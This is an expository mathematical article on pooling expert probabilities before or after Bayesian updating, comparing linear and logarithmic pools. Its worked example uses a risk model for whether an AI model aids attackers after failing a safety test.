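# Pooling expert probabilities before or after updating on new evidence

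## Two ways to combine expert probabilities with later evidence

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied it systematically since at least the 1960s, and analysts use it when they need a single probability for a calculation and the experts disagree. If new evidence arrives after the experts have answered, the analyst must account for it either before or after pooling. Some pooling methods give the same result either way, but others, including the ordinary average, usually do not.

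The problem arises in risk models, which break a possible harm into steps and put a probability on each: that someone attempts an attack, that a tool helps them, that the defences fail. Many of these steps have no long record of past cases to count, so the analyst asks experts. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* considers a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must combine their answers into one distribution for use in a formal analysis. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the example of a climate panel whose three members put the chance of a certain temperature rise at 30%, 50% and 70%. The panel has to give the government a figure, and picking one member's would discard what the other two know.

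The model stays in use long after the experts give their answers, and new evidence such as a test result or an incident report arrives in the meantime. The analyst can ask the panel again, which is called re-elicitation, but that takes time and some of the experts may no longer be available. The alternative is to revise the existing answers by calculation. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, ask whether a panel that must provide a group probability distribution should combine its opinions before or after it learns the result of an experiment.

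Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (2017), list the main interpretations of a pooled probability: a consensus that every member adopts, a compromise for a group decision, or the opinion an outsider forms after hearing all the experts. An analyst filling in a risk model is usually closest to the outsider.

### Bayes' rule and a running example

Suppose two experts assess an AI model. Let H be the hypothesis that the model gives attackers serious help. Expert A puts the probability of H at 1% and expert B puts it at 30%. The analyst trusts them equally, so each has a weight of one half. Later the model fails a safety test, a result we call E. Both experts agree that the probability of E is 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false.

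Expert $i$'s probability for H before taking E into account is the *prior*, $P_i(H)$, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*, $P_i(H \mid E)$. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, here $P(E \mid H) = 0.9$ and $P(E \mid \text{not } H) = 0.1$. A and B both accept these two numbers, so the numbers have no subscript and are called a *common likelihood*. They need not add up to one, since they are conditional on different hypotheses.

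Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P_i(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P_i(H)}{P_i(E)}$$

The denominator is the *prior predictive probability*, the probability that the expert gave to the evidence before anyone saw it:

$$P_i(E) = P(E \mid H)\,P_i(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,\bigl(1 - P_i(H)\bigr)$$

For expert A, the probability of the evidence is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, so the posterior is 0.009 / 0.108, or 8.3%. For expert B, the probability of the evidence is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34, so the posterior is 0.27 / 0.34, or 79.4%.

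A's low prior explains why A's figure may look low after a failed test. Out of a thousand models that look to A just like this one, A expects ten to give serious help and nine of those ten to fail the test. Of the other 990, 99 also fail, so only nine of the 108 models that fail are dangerous. B expects 300 of the thousand to be dangerous, and 270 of those fail, along with 70 of the 700 harmless ones.

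The same calculation is shorter in *odds*. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P_i(H \mid E)}{1 - P_i(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P_i(H)}{1 - P_i(H)}$$

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Expert A's prior odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. Expert B's odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. Both experts read the test the same way and multiply their odds by nine, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 29 to 71 percentage points, because a factor of nine moves a probability much further from 30% than from 1%.

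The rule has the same form for more than two hypotheses. The expert multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. Only the relative sizes of the likelihoods matter, because any constant that multiplies all of them cancels in the division.

### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. With $n$ experts and non-negative weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ that add up to one,

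$$P_{\text{lin}}(H) = w_1 P_1(H) + \cdots + w_n P_n(H)$$

The weights can reflect competence. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50%. If the third does not work on polio directly, the analyst might give her a weight of one fifth and the others two fifths each, which lowers the pool to 46%. Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to a 1961 paper by Stone, "or even Laplace".

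The *logarithmic pool*, which many writers call the geometric pool, is the weighted geometric average. The analyst raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. This has to be done for every hypothesis on the list, because the products generally do not add up to one and need rescaling:

$$P_{\text{log}}(h) = \frac{P_1(h)^{w_1} \times \cdots \times P_n(h)^{w_n}}{\sum_{h'} P_1(h')^{w_1} \times \cdots \times P_n(h')^{w_n}}$$

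Here $h$ is any one of the hypotheses, and the sum in the denominator runs over all of them. In the polio case with equal weights, the geometric average is about 0.438 for "eradicated" and 0.458 for "not eradicated". Dividing the first by their sum, 0.896, gives a pooled probability of eradication of 48.9%.

For a yes/no question there is an easier form. Dividing the pooled probability of H by the pooled probability of its negation cancels the denominator, and what remains is a weighted geometric average of the experts' odds. Taking logarithms turns that into a weighted sum:

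$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{log}}(H)}{1 - P_{\text{log}}(H)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ln \frac{P_i(H)}{1 - P_i(H)}$$

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this log-odds form for forecasts of yes/no outcomes. It is also the quickest to compute.

In the polio example the two pools are about one percentage point apart, so the choice hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for the small probabilities common in risk models. If two equally weighted experts give probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, their linear pool is just over 5%, nearly all of it from the higher number. Their logarithmic pool is about 1%, because logarithmic pooling averages by ratio, and 1% is ten times 0.1% and a tenth of 10%. If an expert with any weight at all gives H a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero too, whatever the others think. If every hypothesis on the list gets a zero from at least one such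 expert, the logarithmic pool is undefined, because the denominator in its formula is zero.

The result of logarithmic pooling also depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Elkin and Pettigrew show this with two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of one half but disagree about how the other half splits between light and heavy rain. If the analyst pools only "rain" and "no rain", the probability of "no rain" stays at one half. If the analyst pools the three outcomes separately, it rises slightly above one half. Linear pooling gives the same probability however the possibilities are divided. The practical remedy is to fix the list of hypotheses before pooling and keep to it. In the running example, the list has two entries, H and its negation.

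### The two orders

The analyst in the running example now has two equally weighted priors, a common likelihood and a choice of pooling rule. The analyst can get from these to one posterior in two ways.

In *update-then-pool*, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to each expert's prior, which gives posteriors of 8.3% for A and 79.4% for B, and then combines those posteriors using the original weights. In *pool-then-update*, the analyst first combines the priors of 1% and 30% into a single prior, and then applies Bayes' rule once, using the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1.

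Both procedures use the same inputs and count the evidence once. An analyst who pools opinions that the experts have already revised, and then updates the result on the same test, mistakenly counts the test twice. Even when the evidence is counted only once, the two orders can give different results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), an applied study that had to choose a pooling method, notes that the order affects the result for linear pools but not for logarithmic ones.

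A pooling rule for which the order never matters has the property of *external Bayesianity*. Write $F$ for the pooling rule, so that $F(P_1, \ldots, P_n)$ is the pooled distribution. The rule is externally Bayesian if

$$F\bigl(P_1(\cdot \mid E), \ldots, P_n(\cdot \mid E)\bigr) = F(P_1, \ldots, P_n)(\cdot \mid E)$$

The left side is update-then-pool and the right side is pool-then-update. The dot stands for any hypothesis on the list. The equation has to hold for every set of priors and every common likelihood for which both sides are defined, so a match on one set of numbers is not enough. For instance, if A and B had started from the same prior, a linear pool would have given the same answer in both orders because they had no differences to average.

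*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) describes a group whose members share a likelihood for some data but may have different priors. This "common likelihood" condition excludes experts who disagree about what a failed test means from the definition.

Some authors, including Elkin and Pettigrew, define the property more narrowly, for evidence that is itself one of the propositions the experts have assigned probabilities to. Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain that learning such a proposition for certain is equivalent to updating on a likelihood of 1 in every state of the world where it is true and 0 in every state where it is false. All the experts automatically share that likelihood, so the narrower version is a special case of the one with a general likelihood. The general version is more useful for risk models, since a panel will often have given probabilities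 for H without ever considering the particular test that someone ran months later.

### Where the question came from

The statistician Albert Madansky introduced the property in 1964 in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND. He proposed as an axiom of group rationality that a group's decisions should look like those of a Bayesian to an outsider, hence the word "externally". The outsider sees one probability before the evidence and another after it. If a single person held the first probability and reasoned by Bayes' rule, the evidence would determine the second. A group that pools its members' revised opinions using a rule without this property can announce a second probability that no such person could have reached from the first.

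The literature on this condition is hard to search because later writers often rediscovered or renamed it. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) collects the names. Among statisticians, McConway called it "data independence preservation" in 1978, Weerahandi and Zidek called it "prior-to-posterior coherence" in the same year, and Bordley called it the "weak likelihood ratio axiom" in 1982. Among economists, Molavi and colleagues called it "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in 2018, a phrase voting theorists already use for something else. Dietrich called it "dynamic rationality" in 2021. Yang calls it "commutativity", after the mathematical term for operations whose order can be swapped without changing the result.

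While Madansky was concerned with how a group looks from outside, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in 1968 how its members might behave. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) recounts his argument that when the order affects the result, members may try to increase their influence on the consensus by insisting that the group combine their opinions before anyone knows how an experiment turned out. In the running example, both experts accept the same likelihood, so each can work out in advance what either order would yield if the model passed the test or failed it. They may therefore argue for one order because they prefer the final number it would produce.

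People other than the experts can also gain from the order of pooling and updating. Stewart and Ojea Quintana describe a related worry, which they credit to Dietrich and List, that someone who holds relevant information can raise the influence of some opinions over others by choosing when to disclose it. For example, a developer with a failed test result could release it before the panel's probabilities are pooled or wait until afterwards. Under an externally Bayesian rule with a common likelihood, neither the experts nor the developer could gain from the order alone. Faria and Smith add a practical advantage, which they take from Genest: once a group using such a rule has agreed on its pool, the members need not meet again when the data come in.

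## Why logarithmic pools give the same answer in either order

A logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds, and evidence that they all read the same way moves every expert's log-odds by the same amount. In the running example, the failed test multiplies both experts' odds by 9, which adds ln 9, about 2.2, to each expert's log-odds and therefore to the average. The analyst gets the same answer by adding 2.2 to each expert's log-odds before averaging or to the average afterwards. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) similarly interprets the logarithmic pool as averaging the amounts of evidence that the experts have for an event.

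### The proof

Under pool-then-update, the analyst starts from A's prior odds of 1/99 and B's of 3/7. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of their product, 0.0658, a probability of 6.2%. The failed test multiplies the odds by 9, giving odds of 0.592, a probability of 37.2%.

Under update-then-pool, the experts' odds after the test are 1/11 and 27/7. The square root of their product is again 0.592, so the answer is still 37.2%. If the model had passed the test, the likelihood ratio would have been 1/9, and both orders would have given 0.7%.

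For the general case, let $L(h)$ be the common likelihood under hypothesis $h$. Under update-then-pool, each expert first applies Bayes' rule:

$$P_i(h \mid E) = \frac{L(h)\,P_i(h)}{P_i(E)}$$

The analyst then raises each posterior to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(h \mid E)^{w_i} = L(h)^{w_1 + \cdots + w_n} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(h)^{w_i} \times \frac{1}{\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(E)^{w_i}}$$

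The likelihood enters once for each expert, with that expert's weight as its exponent. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, and the weights add up to one, so exactly one $L(h)$ comes out. The last factor contains only the prior predictive probabilities. It is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when the analyst rescales the products to add up to one. That leaves

$$P(h) = \frac{L(h) \prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}}{\sum_{h'} L(h') \prod_i P_i(h')^{w_i}}$$

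Under pool-then-update, the pooled prior is proportional to $\prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}$. Bayes' rule multiplies it by $L(h)$ and rescales, which produces the same expression.

The cancellation removes information about how well each expert predicted the result. A gave the failed test a probability of 10.8% and B gave it 34%, but B's better prediction has no effect on the pooled posterior. Shifting the weights to reward B would be a different rule, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof also fails if the experts disagree about the likelihood.

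The same argument covers each later piece of evidence, so the analyst can pool at any point in a series of tests. Suppose the model fails a second test with the same likelihoods, and the two results are independent once we know whether H is true. The pooled odds become 0.0658 × 81, which is equivalent to a probability of 84.2%, whether the analyst pools before the first test, between the two or after both.

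### Which other rules have this property

Many other pooling rules also give the same answer in either order if there are no further restrictions on the rule. A common likelihood multiplies both experts' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. B's odds are about 42 times A's both before and after the failed test. The analyst could therefore let the weights depend on this ratio, for instance by giving the lower expert three quarters of the weight whenever the odds differ by more than a factor of ten. The weights would be the same before and after the test, so the final answer would be the same in either order. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) notes that the externally Bayesian rules have been fully characterized but have no simple structure.

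The best-known theorems also require the pooled probability of a hypothesis to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that hypothesis, apart from the final rescaling. Statisticians call this a *likelihood principle*. Suppose the four hypotheses are that a model gives attackers no help, slight help, serious help or decisive help. The way an expert divides the remaining probability among the other three hypotheses can then affect the pooled probability of "serious help" only through the rescaling. The condition excludes rules that compare the experts' whole distributions before choosing their weights. Faria and Smith regard it as strong and rather arbitrary, particularly when the experts give a joint distribution for several quantities.

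Genest proved the converse for continuous quantities in 1984. If a rule is externally Bayesian, and a single function turns the experts' densities at each point into the pooled density there before rescaling, then the rule is a logarithmic pool with non-negative weights that add up to one. (Copying a single expert counts as giving that expert all the weight.)

In 1986 Genest and colleagues allowed the function to vary from one hypothesis to another. The rule must then have the form

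$$P(h) = \frac{g(h) \prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}}{\sum_{h'} g(h') \prod_i P_i(h')^{w_i}}$$

where $g$ is a positive, bounded function that does not depend on the experts' opinions. For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum. The weights still have to add up to one, but some may be negative. The theorem also assumes that the possibilities divide into at least four parts that are not negligible, according to Faria and Smith, who credit McConway with a corresponding result for countable lists in 1978.

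The function $g$ tilts the pool towards some hypotheses regardless of the experts' opinions. If $g$ is twice as large for H as for its negation, the pooled prior in the running example rises from 6.2% to 11.6% and the posterior from 37.2% to 54.2%. The order still makes no difference, because the factor of two is applied only once either way. Koliander and colleagues suggest that such a factor could represent the opinion of whoever does the pooling. A drawback is that it overrides agreement. For example, if two experts both say 30%, the pooled probability is 46%. Koliander and colleagues list a version of the theorem for continuous quantities that also requires the pool to preserve unanimous opinions, and this requirement brings back the ordinary logarithmic pool.

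A negative weight moves the pooled probability away from that expert's. With a weight of 1.5 for B and −0.5 for A, the pooled prior is 73.6%, far above either expert's figure, and few analysts would want that result. The exponents on the likelihood still add up to one, so pooling before or after updating gives the same answer. Koliander and colleagues note that negative weights can arise only for discrete distributions.

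External Bayesianity also conflicts with another attractive property, that the pooled probability of any event depends only on that event and the experts' probabilities for it. Koliander and colleagues show that, for continuous quantities, any rule with both properties must copy one expert. The logarithmic pool's result, unlike the linear pool's, depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Another externally Bayesian formula therefore couldn't remove this dependence without copying one expert.

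### The median

For a yes/no hypothesis, the median of an odd number of experts also gives the same answer in both orders. If a third expert, C, puts the probability of H at 10%, the three priors are 1%, 10% and 30%, and their median is 10%, or odds of 1/9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives even odds, or 50%. Updating first gives posteriors of 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, and their median is also 50%. The answers match because a common likelihood ratio doesn't change the experts' ranking, so C stays in the middle.

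This does not contradict the theorems, because they require more than two hypotheses. With only two, external Bayesianity requires only that if every expert's odds are multiplied by the same factor, the pooled odds are multiplied by that factor too. The median, the highest odds on the panel and the arithmetic average of the odds all meet this requirement. The likelihood principle does not exclude the median either, since an expert's probability for H determines the probability for its negation.

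A third hypothesis adds a further constraint. The pooled odds of $a$ against $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ against $b$ times the odds of $b$ against $c$. Suppose three experts give the following probabilities:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The median odds are 2 for $a$ against $b$ and 2 for $b$ against $c$. The odds of $a$ against $c$ should then be 4, but their median is 1/2, so no single distribution matches all three medians. The analyst could instead take the median probability of each hypothesis and rescale, but then the result depends on whether pooling or updating comes first. If the evidence is nine times as probable under $a$ as under $b$ or $c$, the probability of $a$ is 81.8% when pooling comes first and 78.4% when updating does.

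For the median to give the same answer in either order, the panel must also have an odd number of members. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) recounts an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes/no questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. With 12 forecasts, the usual median is the average of the middle two. This average is a linear pool of two opinions, and it generally gives different answers when pooling comes before updating and when it comes after.

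### Uncertain evidence

So far the experts have known for certain that the model failed. Suppose instead that the log file is damaged and suggests a failure without proving it. *Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles this by averaging what the expert would believe in each case. If $q(E)$ is the expert's new probability that the model failed, the new probability of H is

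$$q(H) = q(E)\,P(H \mid E) + \bigl(1 - q(E)\bigr)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Wagner (2009), in *Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, proved that a pooling rule for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with updating on uncertain evidence. The result requires the experts to agree on the strength of that evidence, measured as the ratio of new odds to old odds. It does not hold if they agree only on the new probability that the model failed.

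Suppose both experts think the damaged file multiplies the odds of a failure versus a pass by 4. This gives a likelihood ratio for H of (0.9 × 4 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9), or about 2.85. The pooled probability is 15.8% in either order.

Suppose instead that the experts agree there is an 80% probability that the model failed. The analyst pools their probabilities for all four combinations of H or not H with failed or passed. Pool-then-update gives a probability of 29.9% for H, and update-then-pool gives 27.6%. The experts started from different expectations about the test, so the same final figure represents different amounts of evidence. To reach 80%, A has to multiply the odds of failure by 33, and B by only 7.8. As Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain in their account of Wagner's work, a posterior mixes the observation with the prior, whereas the ratio of new to old odds isolates the effect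 of the observation. An analyst with a doubtful incident report should ask the experts how strongly it favours one account over another, rather than how sure they now are that the incident happened.

### Weights that do not add up to one

*Extremizing* means pushing a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power above one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, cite two reasons for this from Baron and colleagues (2014). First, the probability scale compresses forecasts near its ends. Second, forecasters may each hold partly independent information, so a group that leans one way may together have a stronger case than its average member.

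Raising the odds to the power 1.5 is the same as multiplying every expert's weight by 1.5. In the running example, each weight becomes 0.75, and the exponent on the likelihood rises from 1 to 1.5. The likelihood ratio of 9 then counts as $9^{1.5}$, or 27, if the analyst extremizes after the experts have updated, but as 9 if the analyst extremizes the pooled prior and then updates.

| | Pooled prior | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
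|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 6.2% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Weights add up to 1.5 | 1.7% | 31.3% | 13.2% |

Experts' partly independent information is a reason to extremize their priors, which may rest on things only one expert knows. It does not justify counting a public test result as 27, since both experts read the same result. An analyst who extremizes for this reason should do so before applying the test.

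The problem can also arise without deliberate extremizing. Peng and colleagues fit a log-odds pool to past forecasts from language models. The fitted coefficients can change the overall scale of the combination as well as each model's share in it. If the coefficients add up to 1.2, a likelihood ratio of 9 that every forecaster has already used counts as about 14.

### Evidence that only one expert has seen

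Suppose only A learns of the failed test. A's odds rise from 1/99 to 1/11 while B's stay at 3/7, and the logarithmic pool gives 16.5%. Pooling the priors first and then applying the test would give 37.2%. The results differ because only A's odds include the likelihood ratio of 9, and A's weight of one half reduces it to its square root, 3. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that external Bayesianity likewise does not apply to statistical models when each has its own data.

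For a private result to count in full, the expert who saw it needs a weight of one. Any expert might be the one who sees something, so all of them need a weight of one. The result is a *multiplicative pool*, which multiplies the experts' probabilities without shrinking the exponents:

$$P(h) \propto g(h) \times P_1(h) \times \cdots \times P_n(h)$$

The function $g$ corrects for what the experts already had in common. Suppose they all began with the same prior $P_0$ and then each saw different evidence, independent given the true hypothesis. Each expert's posterior is then proportional to the prior times the likelihood of their private evidence. Multiplying $n$ posteriors includes the prior $n$ times, so the analyst has to divide by $P_0(h)^{n-1}$. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives this formula and stresses that the experts don't have to reveal their private evidence, which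 may be too complex to describe.

In Dietrich's example, every member of a group gives H a probability of 70%. For a group of two, the formula gives the following results:

| Shared prior | Each member's posterior | Pooled posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 57.6% |

If two members both give H a probability of 70%, an analyst who sees only those answers cannot tell whether they found evidence for H or against it. If their prior was 50%, both found evidence for H, and together they have more than either has alone. If their prior was 80%, both found evidence against it. Dietrich concludes that pooling private information requires each person's prior as well as their posterior.

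That also suggests a way to handle A's private test, which multiplied A's odds by 9 and left B's unchanged. Once the analyst has chosen 6.2% as the pooled prior, multiplying its odds by the full factor of 9 gives 37.2%.

Multiplicative pooling makes the opposite mistake when the evidence is public. If both experts update on the same failed test, the pool counts its likelihood ratio of 9 twice, as 81. Dietrich proves in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that no rule can handle both public and private evidence correctly when the evidence can have any likelihood. The rule would have to include the same likelihood $n$ times if the $n$ experts updated on it one at a time, but only once if they all updated together.

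The conflict disappears if the evidence is itself on the list of things to which the experts give probabilities. Learning it then only rules entries out, so every likelihood is 1 or 0, and neither number changes when the analyst raises it to a positive power. Dietrich works out which weights each situation requires for a weighted geometric rule:

| Who learns the evidence | Evidence that only rules out entries on the list | Evidence with any likelihood |
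|---|---|---|
| Everyone | At least one weight above zero | Weights add up to one |
| One expert | Every weight above zero | Every weight equal to one |
| Any subgroup | Every weight above zero | No rule works |

His theorems assume that there are more than two possibilities and that every expert considers the same one or more of them possible. Where a rule exists, he also shows that no other kind of rule works if the pool must stay uniform when every expert's opinion is uniform and must not jump when opinions change slightly. The second condition is not needed in the case where one expert alone learns the evidence, which can have any likelihood.

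The choice of list can change the result considerably. In the running example, pooling H alone gave 16.5%. Suppose the analyst instead pools the four combinations of H or not H with failed or passed, and only A learns that the model failed. A's probabilities for the two "passed" entries fall to zero, so the pool drops those entries and combines both experts' figures for the other two, which gives 37.2%. B has still not heard about the test, but B's original answers already included how likely H would be if the model failed.

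Dietrich gives an argument for treating nearly all evidence as private, since two people who watch the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles. For a panel on a risk model, though, a published test result is close enough to public. When the analyst applies one likelihood to every expert's old answers, the evidence is public by construction, and the weights should add up to one. Private evidence is more of a concern when experts revise their own answers before sending them in.

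In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg study a different kind of order, the order in which a person consults several peers. The person revises related beliefs by Jeffrey conditioning after each consultation. Among the standard pooling rules, only a multiplicative rule they call "upco" makes this order irrelevant. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes that Dietrich and List regard the version with a constant $g$ as plausible only for people without shared background information, so the result is not a reason to use upco on experts who share most of their evidence.

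### An expert who says zero

If A had said 0% instead of 1%, the pooled prior would also be 0%, and no number of failed tests could raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. Pooling before or after updating would still give the same answer, 0%, but B's probability and the test results would have no effect on it.

Dietrich defends this kind of deference on the grounds that a rational member who is certain of something presumably has conclusive evidence, so the group should adopt the certainty. A's certainty that the model did not pass, in the four-way list above, is a good example. But an expert who writes "0%" on a questionnaire about a rare event may only mean that the probability is too small to bother with.

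If the analyst replaces the zero with a small number afterwards, the choice of number affects the result. The pooled posterior after the failed test is 5.6% if the analyst enters 0.01% for A, but 0.6% if the analyst enters 0.0001%. The analyst should therefore ask A, before pooling, for the smallest probability that A would defend.

When experts assign zero probability to some hypotheses, new evidence can also make a defined pool undefined. Suppose A rules out one of three hypotheses, B rules out another, and a later test eliminates the third, the only one that both considered possible. The theorems don't cover such cases, and Dietrich shows that this restriction is necessary. Under his other conditions, the only rules that cover every possible combination of opinions and respond correctly to public evidence of any likelihood are those that copy one expert.

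### Priors written by language models

*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) uses external Bayesianity to justify a method for combining priors that language models write. Each model reads a different description of a problem and returns a probability distribution. A central server then forms a logarithmic pool with weights that add up to one. In one test, two models receive conflicting hints about whether a coin favours heads or tails. Each states its prior as a beta distribution, whose two parameters act roughly like earlier counts of heads and tails. With equal weights, the pool averages the parameters. If the coin then gave eight heads and two tails, updating would add 8 and 2 to each model's parameters, or to their averages if the priors had already been pooled, so both orders would give the same distribution.

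Huang describes the logarithmic pool as the only externally Bayesian rule, but this is true only under the conditions above. For more complicated priors, the exact pool has too many components to be workable, so the server uses a simpler approximation. The proof covers only the exact pool, so the two orders may give slightly different results with the approximation.

The choice of weights also affects how confident the pooled prior is. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models from Anthropic and Google for priors on regression coefficients. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even across the two companies, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A pool that gives each answer a weight of one treats the answers as independent evidence. With 20 equally confident answers, its variance would be one twentieth that of a single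 answer, but any shared error would remain. Weights that add up to one avoid this false precision, because 20 identical priors then pool to the same prior.

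## Why linear pools give two different answers

The experts' probabilities for the evidence cancel out of a logarithmic pool but not a linear one. If the analyst pools first, the failed test shifts weight towards expert B, who thought a failure fairly likely, and away from expert A, who did not. If the analyst updates first, each expert keeps the original weight of one half.

Under update-then-pool, the analyst averages the posteriors of 8.3% and 79.4% to get 43.9%. Under pool-then-update, the analyst averages the priors of 1% and 30% to get 15.5%, or odds of 0.183. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives odds of 1.65, or a probability of 62.3%. The two answers are 18.4 percentage points apart.

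### How pooling first changes the weights

Under pool-then-update, Bayes' rule applied to the pooled prior gives

$$P_{\text{lin}}(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \sum_i w_i P_i(H)}{P_{\text{lin}}(E)}$$

where $P_{\text{lin}}(E) = \sum_i w_i P_i(E)$ is the linear pool of the experts' prior predictive probabilities. For each expert, Bayes' rule also means that $P(E \mid H)\,P_i(H) = P_i(E)\,P_i(H \mid E)$. Substituting this into the numerator gives

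$$P_{\text{lin}}(H \mid E) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i P_i(E)}{P_{\text{lin}}(E)}\, P_i(H \mid E)$$

The right side is a linear pool of the same posteriors that update-then-pool averages, but with different weights. Each expert's new weight is the old weight times the probability that the expert gave to the evidence, divided by $P_{\text{lin}}(E)$ so that the new weights add up to one. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, credits the general result to Howard Raiffa's 1968 book.

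In the running example, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.108 = 0.054 before rescaling, and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17. Dividing each by their sum, 0.224, gives 24.1% for A and 75.9% for B. The average of 8.3% and 79.4% with these weights is 62.3%, as before.

The shift can be much larger. In an example from Yang, Alice assigns 90% probability to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain it is mild and Bob is still certain it is severe, so update-then-pool with equal weights gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2. Pool-then-update gives 1/11, because Alice's initial probability of an outbreak was only a tenth of Bob's.

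With several pieces of evidence, a linear pool can give more than two answers. After the second failed test considered earlier, it gives 71.1% if the analyst pools after both tests, 87.6% if between them, and 93.7% if before either. The logarithmic pool gives 84.2% in all three cases.

### The size of the gap

Subtracting the update-then-pool answer from the pool-then-update answer gives

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i P_i(E)\,P_i(H \mid E)}{P_{\text{lin}}(E)} - \sum_i w_i P_i(H \mid E) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_w\bigl(P_i(E),\, P_i(H \mid E)\bigr)}{P_{\text{lin}}(E)}$$

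The numerator on the right is the weighted covariance of $P_i(E)$ and $P_i(H \mid E)$ across the experts, which is the weighted average of their products minus the product of their weighted averages. It is positive if the experts who gave the evidence a higher probability also tend to have higher posteriors, and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

For two experts, the covariance is the product of the two weights, the difference between their probabilities for E, and the difference between their posteriors. In the running example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.232 × 0.711 = 0.0412. Dividing by the pooled probability of E, 0.224, gives 0.184, the gap of 18.4 points.

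A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so the gap equals

$$\text{correlation} \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of } P_i(E)}{\text{average of } P_i(E)} \times \text{standard deviation of } P_i(H \mid E)$$

The middle factor measures relative disagreement about the evidence. It is the same for two experts who gave the evidence probabilities of 1% and 3% as for two who gave it 10% and 30%, and their weights change in the same way. Because the standard deviation of a set of probabilities cannot exceed 0.5, the two orders can differ by at most 5 percentage points if the experts' probabilities for E have a standard deviation of a tenth of their average.

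With a yes/no hypothesis and a common likelihood, the gap depends on the likelihoods and the priors in a simple way. Write $L_1$ for $P(E \mid H)$ and $L_0$ for $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$. For two experts, the gap is

$$\frac{w_A w_B\, L_1 L_0\,(L_1 - L_0)\,\bigl(P_B(H) - P_A(H)\bigr)^2}{P_A(E)\,P_B(E)\,P_{\text{lin}}(E)}$$

Because of the squared term, the gap shrinks quickly as the priors get closer. If A and B had started at 10% and 21%, their average would still have been 15.5%, and pool-then-update would still have given 62.3%. But update-then-pool would have given 60.3%, only 2 points less.

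Which answer is higher depends on the sign of $L_1 - L_0$. When the priors are pooled first, evidence for H moves weight towards the experts with higher priors, who also have higher posteriors, and evidence against H moves weight away from them. Pooling first therefore gives an answer further in the direction of the evidence, unless the two answers are equal. This holds for any number of experts, as long as the hypothesis is yes/no and the experts share the same likelihoods.

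The gap does not keep growing as the evidence gets stronger. For A and B's original priors of 1% and 30%, the results are:

| Likelihood ratio | B's new weight | Update, then pool | Pool, then update | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (test passed) | 42.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 61.1% | 29.6% | 35.5% | 5.9 |
| 9 (test failed) | 75.9% | 43.9% | 62.3% | 18.4 |
| 30 | 88.3% | 58.0% | 84.6% | 26.6 |
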